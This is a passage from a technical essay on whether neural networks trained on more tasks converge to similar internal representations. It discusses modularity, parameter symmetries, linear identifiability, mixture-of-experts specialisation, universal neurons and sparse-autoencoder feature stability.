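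The networks could also recombine motifs. Driscoll and colleagues trained some networks on two tasks, one that required remembering a direction and one that required reversing it. They then introduced a task that required both, and trained only the input that specifies the task. These networks learned the new task about as quickly as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks.

When Driscoll and colleagues trained much larger networks without noise, the networks still shared motifs between related tasks. They had ample room to keep the tasks apart, so scarce resources don't explain the sharing, and something about training must favour it. The team suspects that the networks' organisation reflects the common steps from which the tasks are built, though they think gradient descent may also contribute.

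Some tasks had steps unlike any others, such as immediately judging whether two stimuli matched, and the networks developed separate motifs for these steps. The same tasks tended to have their own motifs across 48 combinations of design and training settings. Different networks can therefore divide up their work in the same way, a similarity that the $k^N$ calculation leaves out. However, the comparison mainly measured which steps used the same units, so two networks could have the same division of work and still differ in the form of each part.

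Yang and colleagues found that the number of clusters depended mostly on the activation function. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or a rectified version of it had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. That looks like a large difference between networks that perform the same tasks.

However, modules don't have to consist of whole units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on 11 of these tasks and tried to disable each of two tasks while sparing the other. In tanh networks, silencing units didn't separate the tasks, giving a separation index of 0.00. Removing activity along chosen directions raised the index to 0.37 when the directions had to be perpendicular and 0.47 when they didn't. In softplus networks, every method gave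 an index between 0.59 and 0.73.

Linear CKA is unaffected by rotations, so it gives the same result whether a module occupies individual units or directions that each combine several units, and the $k^N$ argument applies to both. But the two tasks in this test, responding in the opposite direction and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, share no computation, so the result doesn't show that related tasks separate as cleanly.

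Saha and colleagues also report that vision models separate content from style and that language models separate grammar from meaning. The evidence for these claims is weaker because it comes mostly from checking which inputs each set of directions groups together, not from disabling one ability and testing the other.

### Tasks that depend on context

Adding tasks can favour a modular solution by ruling out others, the same kind of elimination that the Anna Karenina argument relies on. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) studies networks that had to treat the same input differently in two contexts.

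For example, a shopper might want ripe fruit to eat today and unripe fruit to eat later in the week. A linear readout can't make this choice from ripeness and context, because the answer is the exclusive or of the two. A network can solve the problem by splitting it by context, with some units active only for today's fruit and others only for later fruit. A linear readout can then handle each half. Splitting by ripeness also works, because the answer for ripe fruit is "yes for today, no for later", and the reverse for unripe fruit. Splitting by size doesn't help, because each half still contains the original problem.

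Suppose the shopper also wants large fruit for today and small fruit for later. Splitting by size failed on the first task, and splitting by ripeness fails on this one. Only splitting by context works for both. Johnston and Fusi show that splitting by context always works, while the number of other splits that work falls quickly as tasks are added.

Modularity also depended on the inputs. When each variable had its own direction in the input, the networks developed units that were active in only one context, even if they learned just one task per context. When the input mixed all the variables, a linear readout could solve the tasks without separating the contexts, and networks trained on few tasks had no modular structure. With enough tasks, these networks developed separate directions for the two contexts, but not separate units.

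Networks that learned ten tasks per context represented all the relevant variables together and used them for every task in that context. They also separated contexts that required conflicting answers. Learning more tasks may have made the networks more alike in organisation by making them more modular, but the measures of modularity describe one network at a time, so they can't confirm this.

### Arithmetic tasks that help one another

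How much sharing helps depends on the tasks. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders and looked for the smallest network that could learn each operation. In addition modulo 20, for instance, 15 plus 8 gives 3. When the modulus wasn't prime, networks that learned multiplication at the same time could learn addition at a size 3.6 times smaller on average. Multiplication didn't help with a prime modulus, and neither did combining addition with a task that alternated adding and subtracting, although those two tasks look more alike than addition and multiplication do.

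Networks that learned multiplication with a non-prime modulus grouped numbers by their remainders, such as odd and even, and addition can use these groups too. To test this explanation, the team scrambled the addition table so that its answers followed no numerical pattern. Learning to find the maximum and median of a list had made ordinary addition easier to learn, but it made the scrambled table harder to learn.

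The difference in resource requirements can't explain why smaller networks succeeded with joint training. Any network that can both add and multiply is large enough to add, so the small networks must have had room for addition, but training on addition alone failed to find the solution. A further experiment by Both, Hoover and colleagues started with the two operations and gradually switched to addition alone. Accuracy exceeded 95%, compared with about 15% for networks trained only on addition. Networks may therefore share parts because training finds the shared solution more easily, even if separate parts would also fit.

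The experiment provides less evidence about whether the resulting networks were alike, because the team averaged the similarity tables of many successful networks before analysing how they represented numbers. Averaging can hide differences between individual networks.

### Capacity and interference

If tasks have nothing in common, they compete for space. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyse this case with a simple linear model that learns 32 tasks. Each task has its own features, and a single layer with a limited number of directions has to serve them all. The best layer keeps the features with the highest utility,

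$$u = \pi \lambda$$

where $\pi$ is how often the task occurs and $\lambda$ is how much the feature contributes to its answers.

Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95% of the examples and the other 5%, and each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all higher than the 0.05 of the rare task's best feature. A layer with four directions therefore learns only features of the common task, and a layer with five also learns the rare task's best feature.

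This solution can be completely modular, with no direction serving two tasks. But if no utilities are tied, every optimal layer of a given width keeps the same features. The model also requires the layer's directions to be perpendicular and of equal length, so any two optimal layers have a linear CKA of 1. Modularity therefore produces no variety in this case, and $k$ is 1 for every part.

The team also explains why small networks fail to learn rare tasks even with unlimited training. A small network learns something from each batch of rare examples, but updates for the common tasks erase it before the next batch arrives. A larger network soon performs the common tasks so well that they cause only weak updates, and what it learns about the rare task survives. OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters followed the same pattern when the researchers added new tasks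 to the training text. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks, and tasks interfered less with one another in those models.

These results suggest that the reply that keeping tasks apart takes too much capacity gets weaker as models grow. In a small network, unrelated tasks compete for the same directions, but a large network can give each task its own. But this doesn't prove that large language models keep their tasks apart, because tasks that share a representation and need the same changes to it also don't interfere with one another.

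### Experts in language models

In some layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If each expert handled a different task or subject, these models would be a good real-world example of modular solutions.

The names are misleading, though. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that most experts in its model didn't specialise in domains such as books or computer code. Some tokens went to the same few experts even in very different contexts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why this can happen. A router is a linear map, so it sends tokens with similar vectors to similar experts, and any specialisation comes from the representation that reaches the router. They confirmed this in five language models. When different models answered the same question, their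 use of experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than when the questions were entirely different.

*MoE Lens* (2026) identifies experts in DeepSeekMoE that specialise in particular domains. But experts in a transformer aren't fully independent, because they all add their results to the same residual stream, and later layers have to be able to use what each expert produces. This limits the forms an expert can take, whereas the $k^N$ calculation assumes that each part can vary freely.

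Models of the same design seem to divide their work in similar ways. *PRISM* (2026) describes a vision model that learns from several existing models, called teachers. Different teachers used different groups of experts, and the same pattern appeared in runs with other random seeds after the researchers relabelled the experts to match. The division was sharp in the early and middle layers and less so in the deepest one. Relabelling is reasonable because the order of experts is arbitrary, but choosing the best match makes two networks look somewhat more alike than they would by chance.

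Differently organised models can perform equally well. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that language models with structurally different routing schemes reached equivalent quality. It also cites evidence that two to five experts can handle 14% to 70% of the routing regardless of the subject. If those experts do much of the important work, how the rest is divided among the other experts may matter little for performance.

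Models also differ in how much they separate the same two languages. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what causes the gap.

### When the objection succeeds

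The objection from modularity succeeds if the tasks have little in common, the network has room to keep them apart, training doesn't favour sharing, and each task is easy enough to have several solutions. Adding tasks then need not make networks more alike. None of these experiments clearly meets all four conditions. The recurrent networks had room to separate related tasks but still shared motifs across them, and in the linear model of unrelated tasks each part had only one best form.

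Meng and colleagues' permutation networks are perhaps the closest case, because many of the properties they learned were unrelated. If each property had its own part of the network, networks trained on unrelated properties should have had little in common, however many they learned. But networks trained on four properties were more alike than networks trained on one. This comparison spans two experiments, but it suggests that even these networks shared something across unrelated tasks, though far less than Park's map networks did.

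## Different internals behind the same outputs

Modular networks can vary because each task has its own part of the network. More fundamentally, the representation in any network with two or more layers can change without changing the outputs. If two networks give the same output for every input, adding more tasks cannot rule out one without ruling out the other.

### Recoding between two layers

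The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

$$y = W_2 W_1 x$$

A two-layer linear network with output $W_2 W_1 x$ represents an input $x$ as $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_1$ with $G W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 G^{-1}$ changes the representation to $Gh$ but leaves the output the same, as in Ziyin and Chuang's deep linear networks.

Suppose a network prices fruit by adding size $s$ and ripeness $r$, and its hidden layer holds these two numbers. A second network could hold $10s$ and $r/10$, with readout weights of 0.1 and 10, and a third could hold $s/10$ and $10r$, with weights of 10 and 0.1. All three give the same price for every fruit. But if size and ripeness vary independently and by the same amount, the linear CKA between the second and third networks is 0.0002.

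In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every optimal solution for networks of this kind. Besides being recoded by $G$, the hidden layer can carry extra information that the readout ignores or cancels. Together, these two freedoms allow almost any table of similarities between inputs. For a network that had to place items in a hierarchy, they chose an optimal solution in which the items' representations form the shape of an elephant.

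The table becomes unique if the network must also minimize either the sum of its squared weights or the sum of its squared activations and squared readout weights. In the hierarchy example, minimizing the second sum gives a table that mirrors the hierarchy, while minimizing the first gives one that also reflects how similar the inputs were to begin with. So two networks that compute the same function can still have different tables if each minimizes a different sum.

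Braun and colleagues also looked for a practical advantage that could lead to a unique table, and found that robustness to noise in the weights is enough. Large activations amplify the effect of noise in the readout weights, and large readout weights amplify the effect of noise in the first layer. In the fruit example, a little noise in all the weights causes about 50 times as much error in the second and third networks as in the first. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs aren't enough, because solutions with almost arbitrary tables can do just as well on both.

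They found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. They altered its activations to resemble two elephants when displayed as an image, without changing the predicted class of any training picture.

Their simulations of linear networks also show a weakness of linear fit. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on the type of solution each network used than on whether they computed the same function. A network that keeps a lot of input information it doesn't need can predict the activations of a network that does something quite different.

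### Copied and flipped units

A nonlinearity removes much of this freedom, because it acts on each unit separately and most choices of $G$ no longer cancel. Other changes still leave the output the same, such as copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of such changes can only add, remove, copy or rescale features in the representation.

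Suppose a representation has two independent features of equal variance. One network holds nine copies of the first feature and one of the second, and another network does the reverse. Linear fit is 1 in both directions, since a linear map can ignore the extra copies. Linear CKA is only

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 1 \times 9}{9^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.22$$

because nine copies of a feature have the same effect on the similarity table as stretching it threefold. They have the same effect on distances too, so the nearest neighbours can also change.

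Theiss and colleagues show that networks computing the same function can differ more internally when they are wider. They take a fixed similarity table, which could come from a brain or another network, and ask how strongly the tables of networks that all compute one function can correlate with it. For ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations widens as units are added, until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. With up to 3,073 CIFAR-10 pictures, one more than the number of values in each picture, the widest range generally runs from almost −1 to almost 1. But for 1,000 pictures, the width that guarantees this range is about half a million units more than the function needs.

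They conclude that contravariance may not hold for networks with more units than the task requires, unless something else restricts how the networks compute their outputs. If models grow as their tasks get harder, the range of possible representations might not shrink at all. This is a strong objection if "alike" means having the same similarity table, but a weaker one if it means matching under a linear map. With tanh units, for instance, any network these changes can produce from a smallest network keeps all of that smallest network's features, though possibly rescaled, so a linear readout can recover them.

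ReLU units allow one change that linear fit does detect. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, reversing the sign of every incoming weight doesn't change the total output of three ReLU units whose incoming weights add up to zero. With two inputs spread evenly around a circle and three weight vectors 120 degrees apart, a linear fit from the original activations to the reversed ones explains only 47% of the variance. No smaller network computes this function, so removing redundant units wouldn't improve the fit. But the weighted sums before the ReLU match perfectly apart from their sign, which is a good reason to compare networks there, as Yamins and Nayebi's theorems do.

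Training may limit the effects of copying and rescaling. Developers often use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a ReLU unit has incoming weights of size $w$ and an outgoing weight $a$, and the function requires $wa = 4$. The penalty $w^2 + a^2$ is smallest when both are 2, which gives the feature a weight of $w^2 = 4$ in the similarity table. If two copies replace the unit and contribute equally, each needs $wa = 2$, and the penalty is smallest when $w$ and $a$ are both $\sqrt{2}$. Together, the copies have a weight of $2 + 2 = 4$ in the table, the same as the single unit.

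Theiss and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the squared weights are as small as possible, each feature counts in the table according to its contribution to the output, and under certain conditions the table is unique whatever the network's width. Real training only approximates this minimum. The proof also applies only to networks that compute the same function on every input, and networks that solve the same task may not do so. On the exclusive-or task, gradient descent found six different solutions with two ReLU units each. They fell into two families that computed different functions, and the two families' tables were nearly uncorrelated.

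Yamins and Nayebi propose removing the effects of copies and scaling before comparing networks. They split the similarity table into a core, which reflects the features the task uses, and a remainder, which can dominate the raw score without affecting the task. A theorem like the one for their unit-by-unit match also holds for the core. The raw score may be even more misleading in neuroscience, because electrodes that happen to record many neurons of one type have the same effect as copies.

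Yamins and Nayebi also predict that, among models that perform well, linear fit should be more closely related to behaviour than CKA is. A 2024 study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but Yamins and Nayebi point out that it included many networks with random filters and poor performance. Nobody has tested the prediction on competent models alone. Linear fit removes differences in scale, which could hide a real difference between two models if a feature is too faint in one of them for later layers to use.

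### When equal outputs force a linear match

Equal outputs sometimes do force two representations to match. Classifiers and language models usually calculate the probability of an answer $y$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x) \cdot g(y')}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation of the input at the last layer and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for each possible answer, such as a class or the next token. Comparing each answer with a reference answer $y_0$ eliminates the sum:

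$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Each of these log ratios is a linear measurement of $f(x)$. If two models give the same probabilities, all their measurements agree. With measurements in enough independent directions, one can solve for $f(x)$, so the two representations must be equal up to an invertible linear map. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves this for a large family of models. It also shows that trained models came closer to a linear match as the models and datasets grew.

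The theorem requires diversity, meaning that the differences between the answer vectors and the reference answer's vector must span the whole representation space, and so must the differences between the input vectors and a reference input's vector. Language models such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, can easily meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer can't meet it, because ten classes provide only nine independent differences, too few to span 512 dimensions.

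The theorem also requires exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal probabilities aren't enough when closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure. KL divergence gives little weight to answers to which both models give very low probability, but the linear measurements depend on those answers as much as on the likely ones.

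For example, two models might both give "truck" a probability close to 1 for the same picture. One gives "ship" a probability of one in ten thousand and "frog" one in a billion, and the other swaps those two values. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.001, yet their log ratios for "ship" against "truck" differ by 11.5.

Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general counterexample. In the two-dimensional version, the answer vectors point in different directions from the centre, and each input's representation lies closest to the vector for its correct answer. A second model uses the same arrangement but puts the answers in a different order, so no linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. As the answer vectors get longer, both models become more certain of the correct answers and their probabilities converge, but the representations don't change. In a simulation,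 lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the representations' CCA similarity stayed at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models can therefore come arbitrarily close to a perfect score on their training data without having similar representations.

They found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, while in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss but a CCA score of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which isn't small. The researchers had also limited the representation to two dimensions, where ten clusters have to be arranged in some order around the centre. With nine or more dimensions, every cluster could be equally far from every other,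 leaving no order that could differ between networks.

Models do have similar representations if they are close enough under a different distance, which compares log probabilities and so counts disagreements about unlikely answers. The requirement is strict. For a representation with $M$ dimensions, the guarantee applies only when the distance is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations, which fits Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis.

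These results cover only the last layer. For a language model, they suggest that predicting the likely next words well is not enough to determine even that layer up to a linear map. The model would also have to get the relative probabilities of very unlikely words right, and errors in those probabilities barely affect its training loss.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input, and each hidden unit's activation across all the pixels can be drawn as a picture too.

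The first network comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that generated them. It draws a skull, though nobody was aiming for one. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same form, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull.

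In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because separate mechanisms handle what should be one regularity, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

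Looking at single units could hide a similarity, because the same features might be present in the trained network in different directions. Kumar and colleagues checked this by plotting the directions of greatest variance and by changing the weights in random directions, and the contrast remained. Their evidence is mostly visual, though, and it doesn't establish how well a linear map could predict one network's activations from the other's.

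In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) show that the difference affects learning. They built networks by hand to compute $y = |x|$ so that a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero. They then alternately trained these networks on two slopes, using only positive inputs, and tested them on negative ones. The hand-built networks forgot much less than networks that had learned the function from scratch. Picbreeder networks had the same advantage over trained networks that drew the same pictures. The advantage held only when the new training suited the network's organisation, and too large a change of slope could break that organisation.

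Gradient descent doesn't always produce such disorder. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of a network that drew a butterfly, and rewarded the drawing network when its activations were easy to reconstruct. Its internal patterns became more regular, while the butterfly looked nearly identical. Some of the disorder may be redundancy. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining features were clearer and more symmetric. The method worked best at certain network depths, which varied by picture.

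The main reply in defense of the Anna Karenina argument is that drawing one picture is a very narrow task. A network that draws a single skull gains little from handling both sides together. If it had to draw thousands of skulls with different eyes and jaws, using one mechanism for both sides would save a lot of work. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility themselves but leave testing it to future work. They note that GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. This might mean that broader training unified GPT-4's arithmetic, or only that it gave the model enough separate methods to cover both cases.

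I think the reply is right about the skull. The skull is good evidence that a single task can leave a network's internals almost completely undetermined, which is already part of the Anna Karenina argument. But it is little evidence about networks with broad abilities.

### Which differences count against the argument

Recoding, copying and rescaling lower the similarity measured by linear CKA and nearest neighbours, but not by linear fit or stitching through a linear layer. Tasks can't rule out these changes, so if strong models agree on nearest neighbours, something else must limit the changes. Weight decay is a plausible candidate. The reversed ReLU units lower linear fit as well, but stitching still works because the next layer uses only their sum.

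Rearranged answers are a more serious problem. In two dimensions, a linear map can only preserve or reverse the order of clusters around the centre, so stitching would fail for some classes. This defeats the argument for tasks that reward only the right answer. Tasks that also determine how the wrong answers compare would rule out the rearrangement, so here the argument depends on what the tasks require as well as how many there are.

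If fractured solutions survive broad training, they could defeat the argument by any of these measures. Two networks with the same outputs might respond differently to new training because one handles a regularity with a single mechanism and the other with several. Kumar and colleagues' proposed experiment could test this by training networks from several seeds on one picture of a skull, then on two, four, eight and more. If the two sides of the skull came to share a mechanism and the networks grew more alike, adding pictures would have the effect that adding tasks should have according to the argument.

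## Surplus capacity and features outside the shared core

A task constrains a network's representation only through what the readout uses. Suppose a layer has 512 units, but the readouts for all the network's tasks use only 40 directions of its activity. Activity in the other 472 directions, the layer's surplus capacity, can then vary freely. Two networks could match perfectly in the 40 directions, their shared core, and have nothing in common in the rest.

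The surplus capacity is rarely empty. A layer's random starting weights pass on much of the information in the input, and reducing the training error does not require removing information that has no effect on it. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore retain different unneeded features. The order of the training data can also matter, because a feature that helped early in training may persist after the network stops relying on it. The architecture contributes too, since a convolutional network detects local patterns all over an image whether or not the task requires them. Weight decay may be too weak or too slow to remove all of this.

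### Eight objects and two irrelevant features

Suppose the red and blue triangles and circles now come in large and small sizes, making eight objects. The tasks depend on shape or colour but not on size. Models A and B both represent shape in one direction and colour in another, with values of +1 and −1. Each model also has a third direction that no task uses, with values of $+a$ and $-a$. This direction represents size in model A, while in model B it separates large triangles and small circles from small triangles and large circles.

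Across the eight objects, the two extra features are uncorrelated with each other and with shape and colour. The linear CKA between the models is therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2}{2 + a^4}$$

The 2 comes from shape and colour. The fourth power appears because each extra feature has variance $a^2$, which the denominator squares.

| Scale of the extra features | Linear CKA | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
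| $a = 0.5$ | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| $a = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| $a = 2$ | 0.11 | 0.33 |

A linear readout recovers shape and colour perfectly from both models in every row, and stitching would not reduce performance on either task. But when $a$ is 2, the models look almost unrelated by CKA, and they agree on only one of each object's two nearest neighbours.

Two models that perform equally well on every task they have learned can differ in how well their extra features prepare them for a new one. If the models have to sort the objects by size, model A needs only a new linear readout. No linear readout of model B can sort more than six of the eight objects correctly, because size depends on the exclusive or of shape and the extra feature.

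A defender of the Anna Karenina argument can correctly reply that tasks about size would use up some of the surplus. Eight objects allow only seven independent directions, so five more independent tasks would leave none free. But photographs and text vary in far more ways, so real models may always have features that no task tests.

### The shared core of vision networks

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, measured how much of a vision network's representation other networks share. They divided each layer's activity into principal components, which are perpendicular dimensions ordered by variance. They then used linear fits from each of the other networks to predict each dimension on 872 photographs, and defined its universality as the median correlation between the dimension and these predictions. They compared 20 networks that differed only in their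 random seeds, 19 with different architectures and nine that had learned different tasks, which gave more than 200,000 dimensions.

In each group, most dimensions scored close to 0 and a small minority scored close to 1. Chen and Bonner also tried to predict every dimension from brain scans of eight people who had looked at the same photographs. The scans tended to predict the more universal dimensions better, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.68 between universality and prediction accuracy. This is partly because high-variance dimensions tend to score high on both measures. After they controlled for each dimension's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

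They then kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each network. The similarity between the networks and the visual cortex didn't fall, and on average it rose slightly. Networks and brains may still share more than ten dimensions, because the test used representational similarity analysis, in which prominent directions dominate. Discarding faint ones would barely change the score even if the brain had them too. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that, after alignment, different people's brain responses share dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, far more than a handful of prominent ones.

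The count of unshared dimensions in the networks may also be too high. A dimension that barely varies counts as much as any other, and a linear fit based on a few hundred photographs can easily miss a weak match.

Even untrained networks with random filters share some dimensions because natural images have regular statistics, though these dimensions match the brain much less well than those shared by trained networks. Universality also depends on which networks researchers compare. Chen and Bonner point out that if every network in a group learned to count red pixels, that useless feature would get a high universality score.

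In 2024 Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found a similar link to the brain by varying the inputs. Models predicted brain responses better for pictures and sentences that different models represent alike than for those they represent differently. Both results use scores for how well a model matches the brain, and Höfling and colleagues found that a network can score well without reproducing how brain areas relate to one another.

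### How much the unshared dimensions weigh

The unshared part of a representation isn't always weak. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 pictures of objects. For each model, they tabulated the similarities between pictures and broke the table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension records how strongly every picture belongs to some group, such as animals or food. A dimension's universality score reflects how closely it matches its best counterparts in the other models, corrected for chance.

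The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated breakdowns of the same model agreed much better, with a median of 0.84, so the method's instability can't explain why no dimension scored higher. People who looked at the pictures that belonged most strongly to each dimension found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared.

Yet removing a little-shared dimension damaged a model's similarity table about as much as removing a widely shared one (the correlation between universality and damage was 0.01). In the example of the eight objects, this is like finding that $a$ is often 1 or more. The universal dimensions in Chen and Bonner's study tended to have high variance, but Chen and Bonner kept every dimension, even those with the least variance, while Mahner and colleagues examined only the 50 that best reproduced each table.

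The less shared dimensions also carried some information. In one test, people had chosen the odd one out of three pictures. The less shared half of a model's dimensions predicted their choice 37% of the time, compared with 42% for the more shared half and 33% expected by chance. A session at CCN (2025), a computational neuroscience conference, debated whether features that networks don't share must be misaligned with the brain. These figures suggest that at least some of those features are not misaligned.

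The results are mixed for the argument from tasks. Models that recognised ImageNet pictures more accurately didn't have more universal dimensions. But networks that had each learned a single task in a standard set, such as removing noise from pictures, had average universality scores between 0.05 and 0.12 depending on the kind of task, well below the median of 0.22 for all models. Of these networks, the one that classified objects scored highest. Narrow tasks may leave more of the representation free, which would explain the low scores. The choice of comparison models could also explain them, since most of those models learned about objects and a network trained to remove noise is in a small minority.

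### Neurons that recur across language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for single neurons that recur when the same language model is retrained from a different random seed. They used five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in each of two sizes. For every neuron in one copy, they found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly rotating the other copy's layers, to account for how well random mixtures of neurons would match. They called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

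Only 4.16% of neurons passed in GPT2-small and just over 1% in GPT2-medium. Those that did were unusual in that they were active rarely but strongly, and most had a clear role, such as responding after a comma or in medical text.

The difference in the share of universal neurons between the two model sizes may not be real. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the subtracted baseline correlation can grow with model size. If it grows faster than the best match between real neurons, the share of universal neurons falls even when the neurons are just as alike. Using the same baseline for both sizes would settle this.

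In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT2-small through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little.

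Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons in the model's MLP layers do almost nothing. That is hard to believe, and other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. Nandan and colleagues also found that removing universal neurons did far more damage in the first layer than in deeper ones, so the result may reflect that layer's role more than a general property of universal neurons.

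Even if the 5% figure is reliable, the copies could share more than 5% of their features. One model might represent medical text with a single neuron and another with a mixture of fifty. A search for matching single neurons would miss this shared feature, though a linear fit would find it.

### Features that recur across sparse autoencoders

Researchers try to get around this problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the model's activation space. In the common TopK design, the autoencoder keeps only the $k$ most active features for each token and adds up their directions to reconstruct the activations.

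Training the autoencoder again on the same model often produces different features, which is evidence that the dictionary doesn't list the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's seed and counted a feature as shared if its directions in the two runs had a cosine of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% with a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others.

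The model was identical in every run, so none of the disagreement came from differences between models. This is a serious problem for comparing two models feature by feature, because a feature that only one model's autoencoder finds may well exist in both.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in each run, so their instability may come from different ways of dividing up that region.

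To show how this can happen, the team invented a set of 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80. But there are many ways to cover a plane with a limited number of directions, and a learned feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

Crowding can't fully explain why some features are unstable across runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with many close neighbours were more stable. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to rearrange its features. To check that crowded features weren't simply matching the wrong neighbour, they compared when the features were active. Matched pairs responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best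 matches were nearly uncorrelated. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent.

Their figures also show that recurrence can vary greatly with the autoencoder's settings, even when the model stays the same. On the smallest Pythia model, 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder kept 64 features per token, 56% when it kept 128 and only 3% when it kept 256. With 256, most features were hardly ever active, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so with 256 features per token there are probably many equally good ways to reconstruct its activations.

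### One dictionary for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a single dictionary on four language models at once. The models had about a billion parameters each and came from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each had its own maps into and out of the dictionary. The shared dictionary accounted for 80% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. The features active in one model could also reconstruct about 75% of the variance in another, though all four models influenced which features were active.

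When researchers train separate dictionaries and match them afterwards, they usually find counterparts for only a minority of features. Ognev and colleagues' results suggest that separate training causes much of this mismatch. However, their method rewards features that reconstruct every model, so it favors a common description. They claim only that a shared dictionary exists for the four models they studied.

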